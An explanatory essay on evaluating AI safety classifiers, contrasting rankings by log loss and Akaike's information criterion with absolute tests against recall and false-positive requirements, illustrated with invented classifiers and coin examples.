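# Choosing Among Imperfect Safety Classifiers: Relative Rankings and Absolute Tests

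## Safety classifiers and the two questions asked of them

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a message, an output or an action is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems use these classifiers to stop requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, to filter what a model writes, and to find misuse after the fact. Much of the research literature calls them guardrails or guard models. They all make mistakes, so anyone choosing one needs to know which classifier's mistakes do the least harm, and whether that classifier is good enough to use at all. Methods for answering the first question generally don't answer the second.

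### What a classifier takes in and gives out

OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a typical commercial service for software developers. The service accepts text and images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and violence. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the item as a whole. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags the first but not the second.

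Some classifiers are language models that answer in words, so a developer has to extract a score from the answer. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail adapted to a local language context, uses the probability that the model assigns to its first word, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". If the model produces "unsafe" with probability 0.9, the message scores 0.9.

Classifiers can check a model's input, its output or the reasoning it writes before answering. Input classifiers may read more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on the company's Fable models run on every request and also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Output classifiers differ in when they act. OpenAI's service scores a streamed answer only once it is complete,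 so a developer who wants to block harmful text has to hold the answer back until then, while Anthropic's checks can stop an answer partway through. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that a model's reasoning can contain dangerous detail even when its final answer is a refusal.

No user is waiting for a reply during later monitoring, so it can use slower, more capable models. In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic described pairing real-time classifiers that block with more powerful offline ones that look for attempts to get around them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, in which the model that held the conversation assesses it after each response. The model records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused, and gives a priority score for human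 review.

When a classifier flags a request, the operator decides separately how to respond. The operator may block the request, pass it to a less capable model, queue it for a human reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

### How a threshold turns scores into errors

A classifier flags any item that scores at or above its threshold. In an invented example, a classifier scores ten messages, four harmful and six harmless. The harmful messages score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold at 0.50, the classifier flags three harmful messages and one harmless one.

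Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 3 of 4 again. (The match with recall is a coincidence.) Moving the threshold changes all three:

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
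|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% | 67% |

Lowering a classifier's threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate can rise but not fall, as an EPFL course page explains for classifiers in general. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed item exposes someone to harm, while a false positive blocks a legitimate user. *TWGuard* reports from deployment experience that false positives also raise maintenance costs. Operators can set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic, for example, has described filters whose sensitivity it may raise temporarily for users who repeatedly break its rules.

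The threshold is useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes classifiers whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. Such classifiers give the operator almost no room to trade false positives against false negatives. A threshold can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, and that policies relying on particular scores may need recalibrating.

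Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose the same classifier, still at a threshold of 0.50, is run on 4 harmful messages and 600 harmless ones, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. It now flags 3 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 75% to about 3%. Precision measured on a test set with a high share of harmful messages is therefore a poor estimate of the precision a buyer will get on ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are usually rare.

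Recall, the false positive rate and precision all ignore how far a score lies from the threshold. A harmful message that scores 0.49 and one that scores 0.01 count as the same miss. Log loss takes the distance into account and uses no threshold at all. scikit-learn's *log_loss*, a reference page for a widely used Python library, defines it for one item as

−(*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)),

where *y* is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* is the probability of harm that the classifier gave. One of the two terms is always zero. What remains is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and the log loss of a classifier is the average of this over all items. Lower is better, and zero would mean complete certainty and no errors.

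Of the ten messages, the harmful one scored 0.95 contributes −ln 0.95, or 0.05, to the total loss. The harmful one scored 0.30 contributes 1.20, and so does the harmless one scored 0.70, because the classifier also gave its correct label a probability of only 0.30. These two messages account for more than half of the total of 4.10, which averages to a log loss of 0.41. If the classifier had given the harmful message 0.01 instead of 0.30, its loss would have been 4.61 and the average would have risen to 0.75, while recall at a threshold of 0.50 would have stayed at 75%.

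Everything above depends on someone having already decided which messages are harmful, and these reference labels, which a tester takes as correct, may be wrong. Log loss also requires interpreting each score as a probability, which makes sense only if the classifier is at least roughly calibrated. For example, about nine in ten of the messages that score 0.9 should be harmful.

### Better than the others, or good enough

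A relative comparison is a statement that one candidate does better than another on the same data. It needs only a measure and at least two candidates. Akaike's information criterion, a formula for ranking fitted statistical models, provides such a comparison, as do scores on held-out data for trained classifiers. The weakness of a ranking is that it does not show how well any candidate performs. If every candidate lost twenty percentage points of recall, their order by recall would stay the same. Adding a very poor candidate would make the leader look more impressive without helping it catch more harmful messages.

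An absolute test checks a single candidate against a requirement, which is a limit on error rates that is fixed before testing and does not depend on the other candidates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that AI developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then describe the safeguards, gather evidence and plan regular reassessment, and only then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Setting the requirement first matters because a developer who has already seen the results can choose a limit that its preferred candidate meets.

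In the Institute's example, a usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The Institute also suggests that the developer state which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. The developer must still choose numerical limits. A classifier needs at least two, a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, because it could meet the first alone by flagging everything and the second alone by flagging nothing.

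Whether a classifier is good enough can only be judged for a specific use, because the error rates it must meet depend on that use. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. If a flag means a refusal, that is 10,000 frustrated users. If a flag only moves a conversation up a reviewer's queue, the same rate may be tolerable, or it may give the reviewers more conversations than they can handle.

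Buyers often cannot answer even the relative question. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses classifiers that look for previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of these, all of them opaque, and the paper welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish error rates for a new one. It argues that without such figures nobody can tell whether a system is better or worse than the rest. It adds that the figures help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review, which is closer to the absolute question. With so few products available, a buyer also has little reason to assume that any of them meets its requirement.

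All the candidates may fall short for more general reasons. First, harmful and harmless requests can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that people with bad intentions can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If the classifier gives a harmful request and a harmless one the same score, no threshold can separate them. Second, a general-purpose classifier may have seen too few examples of the harm that a particular buyer worries about. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) suggests that this may be why a general moderation service missed disguised medical requests.

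Users also attack classifiers with prompts written to evade them (jailbreaks), so a classifier that works well on ordinary traffic may fail on these attacks, where it matters most. The classifier also has to be affordable to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) aims for robustness to attack, a lower computing cost and a very low refusal rate in production, all at once. A design that did well on only one of these would be hard to deploy.

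Waiting for a better classifier can delay a model's release. Anthropic avoided a delay of weeks or months when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 by knowingly blocking almost all biology queries instead of refining the classifier first. It made a similar choice in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely benign, which it calls a "safety margin". In both cases it accepted many false positives in order to miss fewer harmful requests. An operator with less dangerous capabilities to guard and less patient customers could reasonably accept more misses in order to block fewer benign requests. In either case, ranking imperfect classifiers helps the operator choose one to use until a better one is available, but the ranking cannot establish whether any of them is good enough to pass an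 absolute test.

### Three invented candidates

In this invented example, a company wants a classifier to block harmful messages to its chatbot. It has three candidates, A, B and C, and a test set of 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages. Before testing, it decides to require recall of at least 95% at a false positive rate of at most 1%. The 1% limit is in line with practice. Zhang and colleagues report their detection rates at that false positive rate, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examines the same level, on the grounds that classifiers in production run at a small false positive rate to avoid blocking harmless traffic.

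The company first computes each candidate's log loss over all 10,000 messages. Then it sets each candidate's threshold so that the classifier flags exactly 90 of the 9,000 harmless messages, or 1%. Finally, it counts how many of the 1,000 harmful messages score at or above that threshold.

| Invented candidate | Log loss | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
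|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 780 | 220 | 78% |
| B | 0.150 | 860 | 140 | 86% |
| C | 0.210 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Requirement | none set | at least 950 | at most 50 | at least 95% |

All three classifiers have learned something about harm, since their log losses are below 0.325. That is the log loss of a classifier that ignores the messages and gives each one a probability of 0.1, the true share of harmful messages in the test set. C comes last on both measures. A has a lower log loss than B, but B catches 80 more harmful messages at the same false positive rate. The two measures can rank A and B differently because log loss averages over every message, while recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on which messages score above one threshold.

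A and B have nearly the same precision. About 90% of A's flags are correct (780 of 870), as are about 91% of B's (860 of 950). But B, the better of the two at the company's working threshold, misses 140 harmful messages where the requirement allows 50, so a company that looked only at precision might wrongly think that both were nearly good enough. The company could lower B's threshold until it caught 950 harmful messages, but B would then flag more than 90 harmless messages and exceed the other limit.

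## What an information criterion measures

An information criterion is a number used to rank statistical models fitted to the same data. The best known is Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike introduced in 1973. AIC estimates how far each model's probabilities are from the true ones, apart from an unknown constant. The constant is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. But because the constant is unknown, the ranking does not show how close the top model's probabilities are to the true ones.

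### The term that cancels

Akaike started from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts than someone who knew the true probabilities. A log score is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Call the true process *f* and the model *g*. The divergence is the truth's expected log score minus the model's:

KL(*f*, *g*) = E[ln *f*(*x*)] − E[ln *g*(*x*)],

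where E stands for the average over the outcomes *x* that *f* produces. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The true distribution has an expected log score per toss of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.611. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.4 has an expected log score of 0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or −0.795, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.184. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.3 has an expected log score of −0.950 and a divergence of 0.339.

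In real problems nobody knows *f*. An analyst can still estimate the second term, by averaging the model's log scores over the observed data. The first term is out of reach, but Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, point out that it does not involve the model at all. It therefore cancels when the analyst subtracts one candidate's divergence from another's:

KL(*f*, *g*₁) − KL(*f*, *g*₂) = E[ln *g*₂(*x*)] − E[ln *g*₁(*x*)].

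Of the two coin models, the 0.4 model has the lower divergence, by 0.155 per toss, and an analyst can estimate this difference without knowing anything about the true coin.

All information about absolute quality disappears with the first term. Suppose a hidden mechanism produces the tosses in a repeating pattern of seven heads and three tails. Anyone who knew the pattern could predict every toss with certainty, so the truth's log score would be 0 instead of −0.611. The two models' divergences would rise to 0.795 and 0.950, making both models far worse approximations than before, but the divergences would still differ by 0.155.

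Log loss has the same limitation. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, writes a model's expected log loss as its divergence from the truth plus the entropy of the truth, which is the loss that even the true probabilities would incur. In the invented example of three classifiers, A has a log loss of 0.140 and B has 0.150, so A leads by 0.010 whatever the entropy is. If many of the messages are so ambiguous that a perfect classifier would have a log loss of 0.135, A has almost no room to improve, but if a perfect classifier would have a log loss of 0, all of A's loss is avoidable.

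### Why Akaike subtracts the number of parameters

The two coin models above had fixed probabilities. Most models have parameters that an analyst fits, usually by choosing the values that maximise the likelihood *L*, the probability that the model gives to the observed data. The logarithm of *L* is the sum of the model's log scores. After fitting, this sum overestimates how well the model will do on new data, because the analyst used the same data to choose the parameters and to score the model.

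Suppose that 100 tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads give 65 heads, so the fitted model has a heads probability of 0.65.

| Heads probability in the model | Log-likelihood on the 65 heads used for fitting | Expected log-likelihood on 100 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (fitted) | −64.74 | −61.65 |
| 0.70 (true) | −65.32 | −61.09 |

The fitted model's log-likelihood is 0.58 higher than the true probability's on the old tosses, but 0.56 lower on new tosses. Over all the samples the coin could produce, this false gain and this real loss each average about one half, so the maximised log-likelihood is too high by about 1 on average as an estimate of the fitted model's log-likelihood on new tosses.

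The same happens for every parameter, so with *k* parameters the log-likelihood is too high by about *k*. Akaike proved this for large samples and models that approximate the truth well. The corrected estimate is ln *L* − *k*, which he multiplied by −2 for what Burnham and Anderson call historical reasons:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*.

Lower values are better. Burnham and Anderson stress that 2*k* is the estimated size of a bias, although many textbooks present it as a penalty for complexity, which makes it sound like a matter of taste. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, add that such corrections are at best right on average and may be wrong in a given case. For example, with 65 heads the two gaps add up to 1.14, but with exactly 70 the fitted and true probabilities would be equal and there would be nothing to correct.

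In small samples the bias is larger than *k*, so a version called AICc adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the penalty, where *n* is the number of observations. For ten parameters and 100 observations, this raises the penalty from 20 to about 22.5. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc when there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter.

### From AIC values to weights

A single AIC value means little, because it depends heavily on the sample size and on arbitrary constants. Burnham and Anderson have seen values from −600 to 340,000. They therefore subtract the lowest AIC in the candidate set from each of the others:

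Δ*ᵢ* = AIC*ᵢ* − AIC_min.

The model with the lowest AIC has a difference of 0. As a rough guide, models with a difference of up to 2 have substantial support, those between 4 and 7 have considerably less, and those above 10 have essentially none. The size of the AIC values doesn't affect this, so a gap between 280,000 and 280,010 counts as much as one between 100 and 110.

The quantity exp(−Δ*ᵢ*/2) is the relative likelihood of model *i*. Dividing it by the sum over all candidates gives the model's Akaike weight:

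*wᵢ* = exp(−Δ*ᵢ*/2) / Σ*ᵣ* exp(−Δ*ᵣ*/2).

Burnham and Anderson interpret the Akaike weight of model *i* as the probability that it is the best model in the set, meaning the one that loses the least information about the truth. The weights always sum to one, whether the models in the set are terrible or excellent.

### The better of two bad coins

Suppose, in another invented example, that someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 70 heads. There are two candidate models, one with a heads probability fixed at 0.4 and one with it fixed at 0.3. Neither has any fitted parameters, so *k* is 0 for both. The log-likelihoods are

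70 ln 0.4 + 30 ln 0.6 = −79.5 and 70 ln 0.3 + 30 ln 0.7 = −95.0.

The two models' log-likelihoods differ by 15.5, so the AIC difference is 31. The Akaike weight is about two in ten million for the 0.3 model and 0.9999998 for the 0.4 model.

The winning model still describes the coin very poorly. It predicts 40 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 4.9. The observed 70 heads lie 6.1 standard deviations above that prediction. If the 0.4 model were true, a result of 70 heads or more would occur about once in 800 million runs of 100 tosses.

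More data would not bring the weight and the fit into line. If the share of heads stays at 70%, both the weight of the 0.4 model and the evidence against it grow:

| Tosses | Heads | Weight of the 0.4 model | Distance from its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.83 | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 100 | 70 | 0.9999998 | 6.1 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 700 | 1, to more than 60 decimal places | 19.4 standard deviations |

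A third candidate, with a heads probability of 0.7, has a log-likelihood of −61.1. If it is added to the set, it becomes the best model, and the AIC difference of the 0.4 model rises from 0 to 36.8. The weight of the 0.4 model falls from almost 1 to about one in a hundred million, although neither the model nor the data has changed. The 0.4 model is still about 5.5 million times as likely as the 0.3 model, because that ratio does not depend on the other candidates.

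An analyst who adds the 0.7 model after seeing 70 heads has in effect fitted it to the data, so its parameter count should be 1 instead of 0. This raises its AIC by only 2, which leaves the 0.4 model with a weight of about three in a hundred million.

### Other criteria, and candidates that are all wrong

Statisticians have a name for the situation with only the first two coin models. In *Bayesian Aggregation*, Yao (2019) describes Bernardo and Smith's classification. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidates is the true process, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true process is not among the candidates, and the analyst has a belief about what it is but prefers to work with a simpler model. In an M-open problem, the true process is not among the candidates and the analyst cannot write it down. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Limitations of "Limitations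 of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that real problems are almost always M-open. Safety classification is M-open because nobody can write down the process by which people come to send harmful messages.

AIC does not require a true candidate, because the divergence is defined for any model. But its penalty can be wrong when the truth is outside the set. Watanabe notes that AIC is then not in general an unbiased estimate, even in large samples. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, deals with this by replacing *k* with a quantity that the analyst estimates from the data. That quantity depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies between observations, relative to how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. If the model is true, it equals *k*. For example, if the model assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it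 is really 2, the correct penalty for fitting their average is 4, not 1. The estimate needs a large sample, and Burnham and Anderson say it is often close to *k* anyway, so they are content to use AIC in practice.

Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no penalty. For each item in turn, the analyst fits the model to all the other data and scores it on that item. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, a model fitted without one of the heads gives heads a probability of 69/99, and a model fitted without one of the tails gives tails a probability of 29/99. The total log score is 70 ln(69/99) + 30 ln(29/99), or −62.11. That is 1.02 below the maximised log-likelihood of −61.09, almost exactly the 1 that Akaike would subtract. The method works even if no candidate model is true, because it uses the observed data as a stand-in for the truth. It does assume that future data will come from the same distribution,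 and Vehtari and colleagues warn that this assumption is a particular problem when the data contain rare events.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, is for Bayesian models, which average their predictions over many plausible parameter values. Its penalty is the variance of each observation's log score across those values, summed over all observations. This helps with neural networks and other models in which different parameter settings can give identical predictions, which makes a count of parameters misleading. Watanabe shows that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation are both unbiased in large samples, even for such models and even when no candidate is true, though the two can differ in smaller samples. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, found a fast approximation to leave-one-out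 more robust than WAIC when prior information was weak or a few observations had a large influence.

Both methods share a weakness that Watanabe thinks many statisticians may not know about. After removing the chance variation common to all models, a sample that makes the fitted model worse on new data tends to make its estimated score better. The earlier sample of 65 heads had the same effect on the maximised likelihood. It pulled the fitted probability away from the truth, which made the fitted model look better than the true one.

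The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, has a different purpose. Its formula is

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

so with 100 observations each parameter costs 4.6 instead of AIC's 2. Gelman and colleagues explain that BIC does not estimate predictive accuracy. It approximates the probability of the data under the model as a whole, which analysts use to work out how probable each model is relative to the others. As the sample grows, BIC settles on whichever candidate is closest to the truth, or on the simplest of them if several tie. Burnham and Anderson call this the "quasi-true" model, because it need not be anywhere near the truth.

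Whether AICc or BIC predicts better depends on the process that generated the data. In a simulation based on body measurements of 252 men, Burnham and Anderson predicted body density from up to thirteen measurements. When only one measurement mattered, the model selected with AICc had a mean squared error 2.5 times that of the model selected with BIC. When all thirteen mattered, some a lot and others very little, the error was 26% lower with AICc than with BIC. Burnham and Anderson consider the second situation much more realistic.

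If no candidate is true, the model probabilities that go with BIC are hard to interpret. Yao says that in large samples, weighting models by such probabilities gives all the weight to the closest model, even if others are nearly as close, and calls the results overconfident. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, therefore classify cross-validation and WAIC as M-open methods, and classify choosing the most probable model as an M-closed method.

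These refinements don't help with the two coin models. Neither model has a fitted parameter, so there is no optimism to correct, and all five methods give the 0.4 model the same lead of 15.5 in log-likelihood.

Combining the candidates sometimes helps more than choosing between them. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend stacking, which picks the mixture of models that predicts best under leave-one-out cross-validation. If the candidates had heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, Akaike weights would put about 95% of the weight on the 0.9 model. Stacking would instead weight them 40% and 60%, which gives exactly 0.7. Stacking cannot reach 0.7 with the original pair, because no mixture of 0.3 and 0.4 can exceed 0.4.

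### Why rank models that are all wrong?

Burnham and Anderson accept that analysts can estimate only differences in divergence, and they warn that a weight close to 1 leads people to believe mistakenly that they have found the truth. They do not regard this limit as a defect of AIC, because they think reality is far too complex for any model to capture in full. They therefore see no point in asking whether a model is true. They think researchers should ask which approximation loses the least information, given the amount of data they have, and AIC is designed to estimate that.

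They also advise researchers to guard against poor candidate sets by using their knowledge of the subject to choose the candidates before looking at the data. Researchers should then keep revising the set, adding new hypotheses and dropping those with little support. On this view, the two coin models are an early stage of an investigation, and the 0.7 model is the next step.

This is a good defence of ranking, but it does not remove the need for an absolute test. If the true probability of heads is 0.70, a model that puts it at 0.69 is false but good enough for almost any purpose. But a gambler who trusted the 0.4 model would bet on tails at even odds, expecting to gain 20 cents per dollar, and would lose 40 cents per dollar on average. Both models are "only approximations", and the gambler needs to know how close each one is.

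Someone also has to notice that the set needs revising. A weight of 0.9999998 gives no reason to look for a third model. The reason comes from checking the winner's fit rather than its rank, by comparing the 70 observed heads with the 40 it predicts. Burnham and Anderson themselves say that the model selection literature has almost totally ignored whether the selected model fits, and that the issue deserves attention.

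### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have had a similar argument about scientific theories. Inference to the best explanation is the practice of accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its available rivals. In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen objected that scientists can compare only hypotheses that someone has thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To believe that the winner is probably true, one must already believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses compared, and the comparison cannot supply that belief.

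Suppose that, having seen the data, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the candidate set contains the true model. Even if the best candidate has 99.99998% of the probability within the set, its overall probability of being true is just under 10%. Burnham and Anderson agree with van Fraassen here, writing that we could infer truth from a weight near 1 only if we were certain in advance that the set contained the true model. They avoid his objection by not claiming that the best model is true.

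But the objection also applies when the standard is the more modest one of meeting a requirement rather than being true, as it is for someone choosing a safety classifier. A company cannot conclude from a ranking that the top classifier is good enough unless it has some other reason to think that at least one candidate is. Giving up the search for truth does not answer this version of the objection, because a classifier can catch 95% of harmful messages without being a true model of anything.

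Defenders of inference to the best explanation have tried to shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Stathis Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the set of candidate explanations than inside it. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, which van Fraassen co-wrote, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply that the burden falls on anyone who relies on the inference, who must give a reason to think that the truth is inside. This seems right for classifiers too. A company that deploys one should have evidence that it works, even if nobody has shown that the whole candidate set is inadequate.

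Other philosophers would change the rule of inference. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* concludes that the most influential defenses of the standard version do not answer the objection, and recommends looking for a more sophisticated version. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposes that people should infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. That usually means waiting until an inquiry is well advanced. A company could follow similar advice by surveying the market before ranking classifiers. The survey would make the company less likely to overlook a good classifier, but would not by itself reveal whether every product on the market was inadequate.

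Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, thinks that van Fraassen's argument is flawed, but also rejects the assumption that comparing rivals justifies belief in an explanation. If Iranzo is right, beating the 0.3 model does nothing to justify belief in the 0.4 model, and the 70 heads count against the 0.4 model whatever its rank.

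## Applying the criteria to trained classifiers

AIC is meant for models that an analyst fits and scores on the same data. A company choosing a safety classifier usually takes candidates that someone else has trained and scores them on its own messages. AIC is practically impossible to compute as written in this case, but the company doesn't need it, because the average log loss on new messages estimates the same quantity more directly. There seem to be no published applications of AIC to safety classifiers, so using Akaike weights to compare them extends the method to a new case.

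### Why AIC fails for neural networks

AIC adds 2 for every fitted parameter, and a language model can have billions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested open guard models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. AIC would penalize the largest of these by 14.8 billion points more than the smallest. Before this penalty, a perfect classifier would score only 6,500 points better on the invented test set of 10,000 messages than one that ignores the messages and gives each a probability of 0.1. AIC would therefore rank a useless small model above a perfect large one until the test set held about 23 billion messages.

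The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how flexibly a model can fit data. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) presents a smooth function that can reproduce any dataset with a single parameter, by encoding the data in the parameter's digits. About 2,400 digits are enough for 1,000 values. AIC would add a penalty of only 2 for this parameter, although the function predicts nothing beyond the data it encodes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an opposite example, a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that is heavier on the higher-order ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, and the extra terms do no harm.

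Researchers disagree about what should replace the parameter count. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions in parameter space the data determine. A direction counts as nearly 1 if moving along it quickly worsens the fit, and as nearly 0 if the fit hardly changes. By this measure, larger networks had fewer effective parameters after training than smaller ones. But Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, consider such curvature measures inappropriate for neural networks and prefer the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from algebraic geometry. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) deals with the same quantity in models far smaller than a language model.

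The dispute arises because subtracting *k*, as AIC does, is right only for regular models, in which different parameter values always give different predictions and the likelihood curves in every direction around its peak. Neural networks are not regular. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. According to *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015), AIC fails for such models at every sample size. *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries* (2022) adds that the effective number of parameters can be smaller or larger than the raw count. BIC also relies on regularity. Because deep networks have so many parameters, BIC would almost never favour one, but Murfet and colleagues point out that the formula's derivation doesn't hold for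 these networks.

Even with the right penalty, AIC would need the maximised likelihood, and developers do not train guard models to maximise the likelihood of a customer's test labels. They use other labels and often have other goals. Pham and colleagues, for instance, train their guard partly to represent the same case similarly whether it appears as a prompt or as an agent's log. WAIC covers neural networks in principle, but Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) computes it from the training data, which a buyer rarely has, and averages over many plausible parameter settings, which would take a huge amount of computation for a language model.

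### Why new messages need no penalty

AIC's penalty corrects for using the same data twice. A company that scores a frozen classifier on new messages uses them once, so there is nothing to correct. For this purpose the classifier is like a coin model with a fixed probability, and *k* is 0 however many parameters the developer fitted elsewhere. AIC then reduces to

AIC = −2 ln *L* = 2*n* × (log loss),

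where *n* is the number of messages. To get the AIC difference between two classifiers, the company multiplies the gap in their log loss by 2*n*.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, likewise use average log loss, with no penalty, to compare models that have no parameters left to fit.

Held-out log loss is a sound substitute for AIC, which was designed to estimate performance on new data without having any. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) recounts that Stone showed in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree in large samples if the model is correctly specified. *How to select an objective function using information theory* (2022) notes that practitioners already use cross-validation for deep networks because information criteria are difficult or impossible to compute for them.

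Adding a penalty to a held-out score changes its meaning. *Classifying daily activities needs posture, reconstructing them needs motion* (2026) compares three ways of extracting features for a classifier. It takes the log-likelihood from cross-validation, which it describes as free of optimistic bias, and adds twice the number of features. Since there is no bias to remove, the penalty acts as a preference for compact features, as the paper intends. The preference is strong, since a method with 240 features is penalized 416 points more than one with 32, and a 10-point deficit already means essentially no support.

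*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) is the closest recent example in language model evaluation. It uses leave-one-out scores to rank four Bayesian models that estimate the quality of a language model's answers. The top-ranked model also came closest to the true quality. But according to the paper, this does not always happen, and the most basic of the four sometimes outranks that model while still missing the true value.

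### From two words to a ranking

The company needs a set of messages with reference labels that nobody has used to build or adjust the candidates. It also has to freeze each candidate, including its prompt instructions, because rewording them to do better on the test messages is a form of fitting that doesn't show up in a parameter count.

The next step is to get a probability from each classifier. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, studied nine guard models and used only the logits of the tokens that stand for the two labels, such as "unsafe" and "safe":

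*p* = exp(*z*_unsafe) / (exp(*z*_unsafe) + exp(*z*_safe)).

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", *p* is 0.88. The formula ignores all other tokens, so if a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, "safe" 0.2 and other tokens the remaining 0.2, *p* is 0.75.

The company then computes each classifier's log loss on each message, subtracts one classifier's loss from the other's, and averages the differences. Here are four invented messages:

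| Reference label | A's probability of harm | B's probability of harm | A's loss | B's loss | B's loss minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.118 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Harmful | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.609 | 1.204 | −0.405 |
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.357 | 0.251 |
| Average | | | 0.468 | 0.472 | 0.004 |

Classifier A has a slightly lower total loss, although it does worse on the harmful message that both classifiers rate as probably harmless. That message accounts for most of both totals. Pairing the losses by message removes much of this shared difficulty. Choi and colleagues point out that the difference between two models' scores can be quite certain even when each score is uncertain, provided that the scores rise and fall together.

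### A small gap and an extreme weight

On the full invented test set, A's lead of 0.010 per message adds up to 100 in log-likelihood over 10,000 messages, or 200 on the AIC scale. B's Akaike weight is therefore about e^−100, or 4 in 10^44. (C trails A by 0.070 per message, so its weight is about e^−700 and makes no difference to the others.)

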